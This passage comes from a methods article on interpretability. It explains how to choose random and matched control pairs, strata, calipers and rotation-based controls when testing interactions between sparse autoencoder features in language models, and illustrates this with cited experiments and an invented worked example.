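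For each part, Kim and colleagues ranked the features by an importance score based on gradients and attention, and kept the top 10% from each input. They formed all pairs with one feature from each input and estimated how strongly each pair interacts. The synergy score averages the four-run formula over random backgrounds, while the redundancy score is high when either feature alone does about as much as both. They then masked 5% of the pairs, by setting both features to zero, and compared the highest-scoring pairs with random pairs from the same pool. These are the results for film genres (measured by F1, which combines precision and recall) and for detecting hate speech in tweets (measured by accuracy):

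| Task and score | No masking | Random pairs masked | Highest-scoring pairs masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film genres, synergy | 0.6789 | 0.5703 | 0.5600 |
| Film genres, redundancy | 0.6789 | 0.6136 | 0.5932 |
| Hate speech, synergy | 0.7004 | 0.6796 | 0.6798 |
| Hate speech, redundancy | 0.7004 | 0.6839 | 0.6745 |

Kim and colleagues say that masking high-scoring pairs is consistently more damaging than masking random pairs, but for synergy in hate speech, masking random pairs did marginally more damage. For synergy in film genres, masking random pairs lowered F1 by 0.1086 and masking high-scoring pairs lowered it by 0.1189, so the drop from random pairs was over 90% as large. This gap of about 0.01 is hard to interpret because the interaction analyses used one trained model per dataset and they report no spread over repeated random draws.

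Drawing all the pairs from the same top 10% of features limits how much importance can differ, but doesn't equalise it. The most important feature in that pool may matter several times as much as the least important one. Kim and colleagues argue that, because the pool is shared, the remaining gap reflects interaction and not just the importance of individual features. But in a separate analysis, they split the top 30% of features into three bands by importance, and pairs in the more important bands had higher interaction scores on all three datasets. If the same trend holds within the top 10%, choosing pairs by interaction score also tends to choose the more important features.

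The outcome measure makes this worse, because the drop in accuracy from masking two features includes their separate effects. Suppose masking a single feature from the pool lowers accuracy by 0.01 to 0.05, with an average of 0.03, and no features interact. Masking a random pair then lowers accuracy by 0.06 on average, and masking the two most important features lowers it by 0.10. Subtracting the two separate drops from the joint drop would remove this difference. Choosing control features with separate drops similar to those of the tested pair would also remove it, but the controls would then be matched.

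Random pairs and the highest-scoring pairs can also differ in how many distinct features they cover. Suppose the pool has 20 patches and 20 words, which make 400 pairs, and a run masks 5% of them, or 20 pairs. Twenty random pairs will cover about 13 patches and 13 words. The 20 highest-scoring pairs could cover all 40 features, or as few as 9 if they combine 4 words with 5 patches. This difference could favour either set, depending on how much the pairs overlap.

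### Sets of the same size

Counting features is even less adequate for equalising importance. The evidence comes from *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which ablated attention heads rather than SAE features in the language model GPT-2 small. The model had to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The outcome was the margin, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one.

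Three primary heads help write the right name, but ablating them lowers the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29 because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating the primary and backup heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects, which counts as redundancy under the four-run formula.

The ratio of 1.9 has to be judged against the ratios for other sets of heads. Random sets of the same size are the obvious comparison, but their effects can differ greatly from those of the heads being tested. In a related experiment, Gong and colleagues measured a joint damage of +0.284 for the three primaries and −0.152 for random sets of three heads. The negative value means that the margin rose slightly when the random heads were ablated. If random sets were roughly additive, that could be because they do little for this task. The ratio is also unreliable for such sets, because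 its denominator is the sum of the separate effects, which may be close to zero.

Gong and colleagues ran stricter controls for their main claim, that they can find the backups by ablating the primaries and ranking the other heads by how much their effects grow. They scored the method by the probability that a backup ranks above a non-backup head, where 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.941 when they removed the real primaries and 0.492 when they removed random sets of three heads. The claim also held against a control that matched much more than the number of heads. For this control, the researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three and kept the 16 closest to the primaries in damage, in the size of the change to the output distribution, and in depth. On two new sets of prompts, the method scored about 0.40 when they removed these matched sets, compared with 0.944 and 0.934 when they removed the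 primaries.

Their results were weaker in another experiment, which used the same method in eight other models to choose heads to add to an incomplete set of induction heads (heads that continue repeated sequences). The chosen heads did better than the same number of random heads in all eight models, but better than each model's next induction heads in only five. Much of the apparent success against random heads may therefore have come simply from choosing heads relevant to the task.

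### An invented example

These studies show how random controls behave, but none uses them to test interactions between SAE features in a language model. An invented example can show what such a test would look like.

Suppose researchers propose that two SAE features interact, and the pair scores 0.42 logits on the four-run formula. They chose the pair before scoring it. They build an eligible pool from features in the same layer that fire on the same prompts, take out the candidate, and draw 999 pairs of two random features. Three of these controls score 0.42 or more. The rank p-value is

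(1 + 3) / (1 + 999) = 0.004.

If the candidate were an arbitrary eligible pair, it would rank this high only about 0.4% of the time, so the researchers can reject that null hypothesis with some confidence. But they cannot yet attribute the high score to the pairing. By the Taylor approximation, doubling both features' contributions would raise a pair's score from 0.105 to 0.42. The candidate could therefore score high simply because its features have unusually large contributions for this pool.

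## Choosing matched control pairs and strata

Researchers can check whether large contributions explain the score of 0.42 by comparing the candidate pair with pairs whose features have equally large contributions. More generally, they can match controls to the candidate on any set of properties, and the meaning of the comparison depends on which properties they choose.

### What to match on

A good matching property affects the score, but is neither the relation that the study claims nor a consequence of it.

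To find out whether a property affects the score, researchers can score a sample of random pairs and see whether the two vary together. The sample should exclude the candidates, since the claimed relation could itself produce the link. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, ran this kind of check on single features. Their score was how reliably a feature fires on new texts that resemble the texts already known to activate it. Across 2,061 features in Gemma 2 2B, this score had a correlation of −0.06 with activation frequency and 0.06 with the feature's highest cosine to any other feature. Correlations of that size account for about 0.4% of the variation, so matching on either property would use up controls and change very little. (A correlation near zero can hide a curved relation, so it is worth looking at a plot too.)

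Consequences of the claimed relation, such as a feature's effect when its partner is present, are harder to spot. In the synergy column of the four-run table, feature *i* raised the logit by 0.5 when *j* was absent, but removing *i* while *j* was present lowered it by 1.7. The difference of 1.2 is the interaction. Researchers who match on the 1.7 are matching partly on the score, which can make the candidate look more ordinary than it is. They should match on the 0.5, the effect with the partner absent.

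In nearly every comparison, researchers should match control pairs on the activation frequency of each feature, not on the pair's average. Two features that each fire on 2% of tokens have the same average frequency as two that fire on 0.01% and 3.99%, but would be expected to fire together by chance about 100 times as often.

Contribution size affects interaction scores and the crosscoder metric, but not a count of coincidences or a cosine, which does not depend on length.

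Layer distance matters because each layer adds to the activation it receives, and much of the information passes to the next layer unchanged. Two features in adjacent layers may therefore fire together because they represent the same thing. Controls for such a pair should also come from adjacent layers, preferably the same two, since the effect of an intervention can vary with depth.

It is less clear whether to match control pairs on cosine similarity and token type. If two comma features interact, their shared response to commas could be a nuisance or part of the explanation. The table puts such properties in a stricter set of controls, which researchers report alongside the main set.

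| Property | Co-activation | Geometric similarity | Shared downstream computation | Non-additive joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both activation frequencies | Match | Match if they affect the score | Match | Match |
| Both contribution sizes | Match only for scores that use coefficients, such as covariance | Don't match | Match | Match |
| Separate effect of each feature | Don't match | Don't match | Don't match | Stricter set, with the partner absent |
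| Cosine | Stricter set | Don't match: it is the claim | Stricter set | Stricter set |
| Layers | Match | Match | Match | Match |
| Token type | Stricter set | Stricter set | Stricter set | Stricter set |
| Number of tokens on which both fire | Don't match: it is the claim | Don't match | Stricter set | Stricter set |

### What counts as the same size

Matching on size can have a large effect, as an experiment on brain signals shows, although it involves neither language models nor pairs of features. Cao, Li and Zhu (2026), in *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation*, trained SAEs on models that process electroencephalography (EEG) recordings. They removed the alpha band (8–12 Hz) from the input and measured how much the features' activation frequencies changed, then did the same with a control band of equal width (30–34 Hz). Removing alpha had 7.33 times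 as much effect as removing the control band, averaged over 27 combinations of model, dataset and layer.

But EEG signals have more power at low frequencies, so removing alpha also changed the input about 3 to 8 times as much, depending on the dataset. Cao and colleagues therefore weakened the larger edit on each trial until both edits changed the signal equally. The average ratio fell to 1.42, and the ratio was above one in only 19 of the 27 combinations.

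With matching, the typical trial on one dataset used only 12% of the full alpha edit, so the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of removing the whole alpha band. Still, dividing each response by the size of its edit was worse. The ratio was 1.32 or 0.28, depending on whether the researchers divided by the change in the signal or by the spectral energy removed. Matching also requires choosing a measure (theirs left spectral energy unequal), but it doesn't assume that the response grows in proportion to the edit.

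The choice of measure also affects results in language models. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, intervened on groups of 6 or 12 features in Gemma and Llama models. Typically, they took a sentence with a singular subject and shifted the group's coefficients to those from a sentence with a plural subject, which should move the model from "is" towards "are". They calculated the coefficients once with the SAE's encoder and once with a least-squares fit, and tested whether the two interventions had the same effect.

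One intervention might simply be stronger than the other, so they rescaled the fitted intervention to match the encoder's, either in the length of the vector added to the activations or in KL divergence, which measures how much the intervention changes the model's next-token probabilities. On 304 new inputs for Llama-3.1 8B, the two interventions' effects differed by an average of 0.181 logits when matched by length and 0.021 when matched by KL divergence. The encoder's intervention made the model prefer the other sentence's verb in 175 cases. The fitted intervention failed to do so in 11 of these when matched by length and in none when matched by KL divergence.

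The KL match looks better partly because the probabilities of "is" and "are" enter into the KL divergence, so equalising it tends to pull together the effects that the researchers want to compare. When Zhang and colleagues left the two answer words out of the calculation, the differences were smaller than with no rescaling for subject-verb agreement, but larger for a task about "himself" and "herself". No single measure of size was best throughout. On the 24 inputs of the "himself" and "herself" task that the other matches all covered, equalising lengths separately at each token position gave the closest agreement (0.012, against 0.047 for KL divergence and 0.085 for total length).

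Researchers who match feature pairs must also choose whether to match on the length of a contribution or its effect on the output. Length is probably safer for the main set of controls because it doesn't involve the output. Matching on each feature's separate effect handles saturation better but comes closer to matching on the result.

Joint interventions add a complication, since two contributions together usually move the activation further than either does alone. In the Llama experiment in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), the researchers steered three features at once, each with a coefficient of 10. The features had cosines of 0.040, 0.025 and 0.035 with each other, so the combined push had a length of

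10 × √(3 + 2 × (0.040 + 0.025 + 0.035)) = 17.9.

For a fair comparison, they also pushed by 17.9 along a single feature. The effect of joint steering held up in three models when the coefficients were equal, but only partly when the total lengths were equal.

If a pair's two contributions have lengths *a* and *b* and the cosine between them is *c*, their joint length is √(*a*² + *b*² + 2*abc*). Two contributions of length 1 have a joint length of 1.41 if their cosine is 0 and 1.95 if it is 0.9. Controls that match the candidate pair on individual lengths can still differ from it in joint length unless they also match on cosine.

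### Bins and nearest neighbours

The simplest way to match is to divide each property into bins. Pairs that share a bin on every property form a stratum, and researchers compare each candidate only with controls from its own stratum.

In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) used bins to study how language models develop during pretraining, with tokens rather than feature pairs as controls. They examined the unembedding matrix, which converts a model's final internal state into logits and has one row of weights for each token. They used probes to predict from a token's row whether the token belonged to a category, such as nouns for animals. A probe might succeed by detecting a simpler property, such as the token's frequency, so one control used random sets of tokens matched on properties like frequency and length, and another shuffled the category labels among tokens in the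 same bins. In Pythia-160M, 33 of the 35 categories exceeded the 95th percentile of both controls by training step 512, and all 35 did by step 1,000. Early in training, a probe given only the simple properties could predict some categories well, which is good evidence that those properties were worth matching.

The number of strata grows very quickly. Five bins on each of four properties make 5⁴ = 625 strata. That count assumes one value per pair for each property, such as the cosine. If the four properties belong to individual features, each member of the pair can fall into any of 625 cells, which makes

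625 × 626 / 2 = 195,625 strata.

A prompt with 150 eligible features has only 11,175 possible pairs, so at least 94% of these strata would be empty. Even the 134 million pairs in a dictionary of 16,384 features would average 686 per stratum.

This is a reason to match on few properties. *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in matching whole texts on the SAE features they activate. Selecting a subset of the features before matching let the researchers keep much more of their data. It also made the matched texts more alike on the true confounders in every setting except the one where the confounder was religion.

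Bins also have arbitrary edges. With an edge at 1%, activation frequencies of 0.99% and 1.01% fall into different bins, while 0.2% and 0.99% may share one. Nearest-neighbour matching avoids this by ranking all the eligible controls by their distance from the candidate. For a candidate (*i*, *j*) and a control (*k*, *l*), a reasonable distance is

D = Σ_p [(x_p(*i*) − x_p(*k*))² + (x_p(*j*) − x_p(*l*))²] / s_p²

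where x_p is the value of property *p* and s_p is its standard deviation in the pool. Frequencies and contribution sizes vary over orders of magnitude, so they should enter as logarithms or ranks.

A pair usually has no natural order, so (*k*, *l*) and (*l*, *k*) are the same control. Researchers can calculate D for both orders and keep the smaller value. With only one property, sorting the two values works equally well. Sorting several properties separately doesn't work, because it discards which value belongs to which feature. A pair with a common, strong feature and a rare, weak one would then look the same as a pair with a common, weak feature and a rare, strong one. Some pairs do have an order, such as features in different layers, or the dominant feature and its partner in the crosscoder metric, and only that order is valid for them.

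Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, matched pairs of features in this way, although they didn't test interactions. They wanted to know how often features with similar directions divide a concept between them and so rarely fire together. For each pair with a cosine of at least 0.7, they found a control pair in the same SAE with a cosine below 0.3 and similar activation counts, using the sorted logarithms of the two counts. Of the high-cosine pairs, 21.6% hardly ever fired on the same tokens, compared with 80.0% of the controls. Rarely firing together is normal for two features, so it is weak evidence of splitting. The high-cosine pairs differed much more distinctively in how often they fired on nearly the same tokens, which 27.4% of them did, compared with 2.1% of the controls.

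### Calipers and balance

A candidate's nearest neighbour may still be quite different from it, so researchers set a caliper, or maximum allowed difference, and discard any match that exceeds it.

After matching, they need to check how similar the two groups have become. The usual measure for each property is the standardised mean difference:

SMD = (candidate mean − control mean) / √((s₁² + s₂²) / 2)

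where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations in the two groups. A value of 0.5 means that the groups' averages differ by half a standard deviation.

Another experiment by Zhang and Wang shows how calipers and balance trade off. It studies single features in language models, so each "pair" in its results is a feature and its control. Zhang and Wang call a feature dominant if it is in the top quarter of its SAE by share of total activation. Written explanations of dominant features were worse at predicting how strongly the features fire on new text. Dominant features also fire more often, which might explain the difference, so the researchers matched each one to a less dominant feature with a similar frequency rank, using each control only once. A caliper of 0.05 allows the two ranks to differ by up to 5 percentile points.

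| Caliper | Matched pairs kept | SMD in activation frequency | Accuracy of dominant features minus controls (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No matching | – | 0.715 | −1.59 |
| 0.05 | 55.2% | 0.034 | −2.45 |
| 0.10 | 69.6% | 0.080 | −2.07 |
| 0.20 | 86.2% | 0.165 | −2.00 |

The gap didn't shrink under any of the calipers, so activation frequency probably doesn't explain it. It's less clear whether the gap grew, because the confidence intervals overlap and the samples differ. The strictest caliper dropped almost half of the dominant features, presumably including many of the most frequent, so its result applies only to the features that remained. Zhang and Wang point out that the features might also differ in type, such as syntactic or positional, which they didn't match on.

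Many researchers accept an SMD below 0.1 as good balance. By that standard, the calipers of 0.05 and 0.10 pass and 0.20 fails. But the SMD doesn't measure how strongly the property affects the score. Suppose log₁₀ contribution size has a standard deviation of 0.30 in the pool, and contributions from features in the matched controls are on average 5% smaller than those in the candidates. The difference in logarithms is 0.022, so the SMD is 0.07, which passes. Interaction scores scale roughly with the product of the two sizes, however, so the control scores will be about 10% too low (0.95² = 0.90). If the candidate scores 0.42, any control that scores between 0.38 and 0.42 might have reached 0.42 with perfect matching.

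Averages can also agree when the groups are quite different. If the candidates' features are all medium-sized, while half the controls' features are tiny and half are huge, the standardized mean difference (SMD) may be zero. It helps to compare the spreads too, and to check balance on properties not used for matching.

A study with only one candidate pair has no candidate standard deviation, so researchers can divide the difference between the candidate's value and the control mean by the standard deviation of the eligible pool. They should use the pool from before matching, because closer matching shrinks the spread of the controls, which would make any remaining difference look larger.

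### Empty strata and reused controls

Matching both members of a pair is much harder than matching one feature. Suppose 5% of a pool of 150 features are close enough to *i*, and another 5% are close enough to *j*. That leaves 7 or 8 possible replacements for each, or about 56 control pairs. To get 999 pairs, the researchers would need about 32 replacements for each feature, which would require a pool of about 640 features.

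For single features, shortages of matched controls can be rare. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested whether ablating a feature harms the model's predictions of the token the feature seems to represent more than it harms other predictions. Each control had to come from the same layer and have a similar activation frequency and typical coefficient, but be linked to a different token. Of the 409 testable features, only 4 had no eligible control. Of the rest, 45% passed the test, compared with 0.5% of the controls.

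An earlier run, with one control per feature matched on frequency alone, gave 46% and 7%. Closer matching explains at most part of the fall from 7% to 0.5% in the later run, because the researchers also switched to three controls per feature and a majority rule, among other changes. Counting only the first of the three controls gives 2%, so the drop from 2% to 0.5% comes from the number of controls and the rule for combining them.

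When a candidate's stratum contains no control pairs, researchers can merge neighbouring bins, widen the caliper, or stop matching on the least important property. They should fix the order of these steps before any scoring and mark the relaxed matches in the results, so that readers can see what happens without them. If a candidate still has no match, it is untested. This is likely to affect the most extreme features, which are often the ones researchers care about most.

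The same feature can also appear in many control pairs. If 32 replacements for *i* are combined with 32 for *j*, each replacement appears in about 32 pairs. One feature that scores high with every partner, like the crosscoder's feature 562, would then add about 32 high scores to the control distribution, and the p-value could hardly fall below 0.03, however strong the candidate was. Capping the number of control pairs per feature reduces this problem but requires a larger pool.

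Several candidates may also share controls. If each control can serve only one candidate, good matches may run out, and the result can depend on the order in which candidates are matched. Reuse avoids this, but an average over controls then needs weights. *Causal Inference via Propensity Scores for Case—Control Studies* (Liu, Koushik and colleagues, 2026) describes one such scheme for epidemiology, in which a control that is one of three matches for one person and one of four for another gets a weight of 1/3 + 1/4 = 0.58. Heavy reuse makes the candidates' results depend on each other, since one unusual control affects every candidate matched to it.

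### How strict the matching should be

Strict matching helps because each added property rules out another explanation. Beating controls with the same frequencies, sizes, cosine and token types is much stronger evidence for a candidate pair than beating random pairs. But strict matching can leave too few controls. It also risks overmatching, which means choosing controls so similar to the candidate that they share the relation being tested.

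He and colleagues avoided overmatching in a further experiment. They ablated the eight features of the unembedding matrix that contributed most to choosing the correct verb form, and accuracy fell from 0.900 to 0.487. When they ablated random features instead, accuracy was 0.931. The random features matched the eight on activation frequency, decoder direction length, and whether they pushed towards the correct verb, but not on how strongly they pushed. Matching on strength as well would have made the controls about as important as the eight features, so the comparison would have detected little difference.

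The hardest property to decide whether to match on is co-activation. Suppose a researcher claims that two features fire together unusually often, because they do so on 2,000 tokens when their individual frequencies predict 200. If the controls are matched on this count, they will also fire together on about 2,000 tokens, so the comparison can't show that the candidate pair's count is unusual.

If the claim is about a non-additive effect, not matching on co-activation can be just as misleading. Suppose every pair has an interaction of 0.1 on each token where both features fire, and the score is an average over 1,000,000 tokens. A pair whose features fire together on 2,000 tokens scores 0.0002, and a pair whose features fire together on 200 scores 0.00002. The first looks ten times as strong only because its features fire together more often. Matching on the number of these tokens solves this.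 Averaging only over these tokens also works, though the averages will be noisy for pairs that rarely fire together.

Even for this claim, matching on co-occurrence might hide a real interaction. A model could learn to combine two features because they often occur together in its training text. Control pairs that co-occur equally often would then tend to have real interactions too, so the candidate pair would not stand out from them.

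Liu and colleagues give a related warning about case-control studies, which compare people with and without a disease. Matching the groups person by person makes estimates more precise, but it doesn't by itself remove confounding and can introduce selection bias. A similar problem arises when researchers select pairs for their high scores and then ask what those pairs have in common. If they match the controls on cosine, they can't learn from the comparison whether high-scoring pairs tend to have high cosines.

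Researchers don't have to settle the dispute about co-activation in order to report useful results. They can use several nested control sets, each of which keeps the earlier matches and adds more. For a claim about a non-additive effect, the sets might be:

| Set | Added match | Likely explanation if the candidate first stops standing out here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (random controls) | The score is ordinary for an eligible pair |
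| 2 | Layers and both activation frequencies | The features' frequencies or depth |
| 3 | Both contribution sizes | Large contributions |
| 4 | Cosine and token type | Near-duplicate directions, or a shared kind of token |
| 5 | Number of tokens on which both fire | Frequent co-activation, as a confounder or as part of the relation |

Readers can rely on set 4 if they regard co-activation as part of the relation, or on set 5 if they regard it as a confounder. If the candidate stands out in both, they don't need to decide which view is right.

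This only works if the researchers choose the sets, and name the main one, before they see any scores. Otherwise they could emphasise whichever set gives the lowest p-value. Each set should have the same number of controls, because a small set can't produce a very low p-value. In a study with many candidates, every set should also cover the same candidates. If the stricter sets lose the candidates with the largest features, the results may change only because those candidates are missing.

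### The invented example with matched controls

The researchers whose pair scored 0.42 logits now draw 999 new controls from the same eligible pool. This time, both features in each control pair have activation frequencies and contribution sizes similar to those of the candidate's features. Of these matched controls, 61 score 0.42 or more, so the rank p-value is

(1 + 61) / (1 + 999) = 0.062.

The p-value was 0.004 with random controls. Matching doesn't change the candidate's score, but it changes the null hypothesis from "the candidate scores no differently from any eligible pair" to "the candidate scores no differently from pairs with equally frequent and equally large features."

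Contribution size could produce such a rise. Suppose the typical feature in the pool contributes half as much as each of the candidate's features. By the Taylor approximation, a matched control would then score four times as high as a random one, so a random control that scores 0.105 corresponds to a matched control that scores 0.42. Only 3 random controls reached 0.42, but if about 61 reached 0.105, contribution size alone would account for the new result.

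The score was therefore rare among random pairs largely because features this large are rare. The two features' joint effect still differs from the sum of their separate effects by 0.42 logits, so the new p-value doesn't mean that the interaction is absent. But about 6% of comparable pairs have an interaction at least that large, so the evidence that this pairing is special is now weak. A p-value of 0.049 would be weak evidence too, and the fifteenfold rise from 0.004 is more informative than which side of 0.05 the new value falls on.

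The researchers should also count how many distinct features the 61 high-scoring controls contain. If one feature appears in 30 of them, the p-value largely reflects that feature. Deleting those 30 pairs after seeing their scores would bias the test, so it would be better to draw a new set of controls and cap how often any feature can appear.

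## Controls that randomise directions, dictionaries or whole models

A candidate pair that outranks its matched controls stands out from other pairs in the same SAE, but the SAE's features could still be meaningless, because the candidate and its controls share the artefacts of one dictionary. Even with random vectors in place of the decoder directions, some pairs would interact more strongly than others, and the strongest could easily outrank 999 matched controls. Near-duplicate features are a subtler case, since a pair may outrank every control only because the SAE split one concept into two features.

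To test the dictionary itself, researchers need controls from outside it. These differ in how much of the original analysis they keep:

| Control | What stays the same | What becomes random | What a difference from the control supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | Model, prompts, size of the push | The direction of the push | The effect depends on direction, not only on size |
| Rotations | Model, prompts, the space that the features span, their sum | How the features divide up that space | The SAE's division is better than an arbitrary one |
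| Frozen dictionaries | Model, training text, the rest of the SAE's training | The decoder or the encoder | Training the frozen part improved the result |
| Randomised models | Architecture, text, the SAE's training | The model's weights | The result depends on what the model learned |

### Random directions of equal size

*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* compares steering three features at once with steering along random directions in Gemma-2 2B. Each feature had a coefficient of 200, and the three directions were almost at right angles, so the combined push had a length of 200 × 1.724 = 345. As a control, the researchers applied a push of the same length along each of five random directions. The prompts asked for things unrelated to the features, such as a recipe for tomato soup. An output counted as degenerate if it was very short or repeated a word or character many times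 in a row. With the three features, 58.3% of outputs were degenerate (95% confidence interval 42% to 73%), compared with 1.7% for the random directions (0.5% to 6%).

The size of the change in activations therefore doesn't explain the damage. But any three features might have done the same, and an experiment on Qwen3-1.7B makes this quite plausible. When the researchers suppressed three features, some outputs kept the layout of a recipe but had codes such as "Vc. 100+" in place of the content. These codes appeared in 7 of 72 outputs, compared with 6 of 2,400 for 50 random directions that changed the activations by a similar amount. The researchers also suppressed five other sets of three features, matched to the original set on combined length and on being nearly at right angles to each other. None of the 360 outputs contained the codes, but between 8.3% and 54.2% were degenerate, depending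 on the set, compared with 4.2% for the original set.

By the measure used on Gemma, every unrelated set in Qwen did more damage than the original set. Gemma's 58.3% might be roughly what three arbitrary features of that strength would produce, and random directions can't rule this out. The original Qwen set stands out only for the codes. The detector for them searches for strings like "Vc. 100+", so the researchers presumably designed it after reading that set's outputs. Other sets may fail in characteristic ways that nobody wrote a detector for.

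Random directions can also harm a model's output. In Qwen, they reduced the variety of words to 0.65 of its normal level, the same as suppressing a single feature did.

These random directions were isotropic, meaning that every direction in the space of activations was equally likely. Real features are distributed less evenly. Many cluster in the same parts of the space, so the cosines between them vary more. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2 2B's activations, the cosine between two isotropic directions has a standard deviation of 1/√2304 = 0.021. In a dictionary of 16,384 such directions, each would have a mean cosine of about 0.06 with its 50 nearest neighbours. For the features in the refusal study, this mean was about 0.19.

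The model's computation is also uneven, and this probably matters more. Take an extreme case in which the output curves along only one direction, *u*, with curvature *h*. By the Taylor approximation, two contributions of length 1 then have an interaction of

*h* × cos(d_i, u) × cos(d_j, u).

If both features have a cosine of 0.2 with *u*, the interaction is 0.04*h*. Two random directions typically have cosines of about 0.021 with *u*, which gives 0.0004*h*, about 90 times less. Any two features that point slightly towards *u* would therefore have a much larger interaction than random directions, even if the features were unrelated.

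Researchers can make random directions harder to beat. To imitate a pair with lengths *a* and *b* and cosine *c*, they can draw a random unit vector *r* and another, *s*, at right angles to it, and use

*a* × *r* and *b* × (*c* × *r* + √(1 − *c*²) × *s*).

Isotropic random control pairs can have the same lengths and cosine as the tested pair, so their joint length also matches. Researchers can also draw directions from a normal distribution with the covariance of the model's activations, which favours directions in which the activations vary a lot. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tried both kinds of random vector as fixed decoder directions for an SAE on Gemma-2 2B. The SAE explained 43% of the variance in the activations with isotropic directions and 57% with covariance-matched ones, so covariance-matched directions are the more realistic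 control.

### Rotations within the same subspace

Random directions usually point outside the small subspace that a prompt's active features span. In a study of how well individual feature effects add up, Ma and colleagues designed a control that stays inside that subspace.

For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features at one layer and one token position. They chose a subset *S* of the 16, subtracted the contributions of the other features from the activation, and recorded an output g(*S*), such as the logit of the correct verb minus that of the incorrect one. There are 2^16 = 65,536 subsets, so they sampled 384 per prompt, including each feature with a probability of one half. On 256 of these they fitted an additive model:

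g(*S*) ≈ constant + the sum of the separate effects of the features in *S*

On the other 128 they calculated the additivity residual:

residual = mean squared error of the fit / variance of g

A residual of 0.05 means the separate effects explain 95% of the variation. The method returned 0.100, 0.300 and 0.500 for artificial functions with known residuals of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5.

The residual is closely related to the four-run formula. Each pair of features adds *I*² / (16 × variance) to it, where *I* is the pair's interaction averaged over the possible backgrounds. With two features there is only one background. In the synergy column of the four-run table, *I* is 1.2 and the four outputs have a variance of 0.595, so the residual is 1.44 / (16 × 0.595) = 0.15. The redundancy column gives 0.14. Squaring removes the sign of *I*, so the residual can't be used to distinguish synergy from redundancy.

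The control replaces the 16 contributions with 16 mixtures of them. With three contributions d₁, d₂ and d₃, one possible set of mixtures would be

(2d₁ − d₂ + 2d₃)/3, (2d₁ + 2d₂ − d₃)/3 and (−d₁ + 2d₂ + 2d₃)/3.

The mixtures span the same space and still add up to d₁ + d₂ + d₃. The runs with everything present and with everything removed are therefore unchanged, but the steps in between differ. In general, Ma and colleagues multiply the matrix of contributions by a random orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection) whose rows each sum to 1. If the SAE's features were an arbitrary way to divide up the space, the mixtures should have about the same residual as the features.

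They used eight rotations for each of 100 prompts in 18 settings, which combine three models with six tasks. These four settings show the range of results:

| Setting | Median residual, SAE features | Median residual, rotations | Prompts on which the SAE beat its median rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, subject-verb agreement | 0.0218 | 0.1196 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, pronouns | 0.1089 | 0.1488 | 87% |
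| Gemma-3 4B, choosing the right name | 0.0213 | 0.0240 | 66% |
| Mistral-7B, comparing numbers | 0.0646 | 0.0656 | 54% |

The SAE features had the lower residual in all 18 settings. The last two rows are close to ties, but in the other 16 settings the SAE beat its median rotation on at least 87% of prompts. The 18 settings share three models and three SAEs, so they amount to far fewer than 18 independent confirmations, but the result is fairly consistent.

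It is less clear whether the gap reflects the features themselves, because uneven contribution sizes could produce a similar one. Suppose the output is the square of the activation's position along some direction. If one contribution moves the activation from 0 to 1, the output is either 0 or 1, and the additive model fits perfectly because there is no second contribution to interact with. If a rotation splits that contribution into two halves, the four outputs are 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 1, which gives an interaction of 0.5. So a set with one dominant contribution tends to have a low residual whether or not that contribution is meaningful, while random mixing tends to even out the sizes. This may explain some of the SAE's advantage. Contributions from a random dictionary would be a useful further comparison, because they would also vary in size.

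Even at face value, the result supports the SAE's coordinates as a whole, not any specific pair. A residual of 0.02 that comes entirely from pairs could mean that one pair has an interaction of 0.57 standard deviations of the output and the other 119 have none, or that all 120 have interactions of about 0.05. Researchers also can't apply the control to a single pair, because with only two contributions, the matrices that preserve the sum either change nothing or swap the two.

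Ma and colleagues then added terms for all 120 pairs to the additive model, which raised the number of coefficients from 17 to 137. The larger model ranked the held-out subsets more accurately in all 18 settings. To check whether it did better only because it had more coefficients, they replaced the pairwise terms with 120 random third-order terms, each involving three features, and repeated this with 50 random selections per prompt. The pairwise terms did better in every setting.

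This control was easy to beat, though, because the random third-order terms did worse than no extra terms. Ma and colleagues measured how often a model put two subsets in the wrong order, giving more weight to pairs of subsets with very different outputs. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral, this error was 0.0007 with no extra terms, 0.00003 with pairwise terms and 0.0012 with third-order terms, and the same ordering held in all 18 settings. The third-order models probably overfit, since 137 coefficients are a lot to fit to 256 runs. They also included only 120 of the 560 possible triples, whereas the pairwise model included every pair. The comparison is good evidence that pairs carry information about the output, but it doesn't measure how much third-order structure there is.

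Pairwise terms helped less reliably in the steering experiment. They improved the prediction of overall accuracy on 1,400 exam questions, but increased the held-out residual in 5 of the 14 subject areas. In law, the residual rose from 0.77 to 0.93. Each area had only 100 questions, so its accuracy was noisy.

The rotations were especially useful for interpreting a trend across layers. The residual of the SAE features fell between an early and a late layer in eight of nine comparisons. For name copying in Mistral, it fell from 0.177 at layer 8 to 0.020 at layer 24. The exception was name copying in Llama, where it rose from 0.200 to 0.256. The residual of the rotations also fell in eight of nine comparisons, so part of the trend must come from the model, and not only from SAEs finding cleaner features in later layers. After a late layer, less nonlinear computation remains in which features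 could interact. The SAE features still had lower residuals than the rotations at every layer tested.

### Frozen and random dictionaries

Good reconstruction doesn't show whether the effects of an SAE's features are additive, though it is often the main evidence that the SAE has found the right features. Ma and colleagues compared six SAEs for the same layer of Gemma-3 1B and counted how often the additive model predicted the wrong direction for a change in output. This error rate correlated with the additivity residual at 0.27 to 0.43, depending on the task, and with the SAE's reconstruction error at −0.11 to −0.01.

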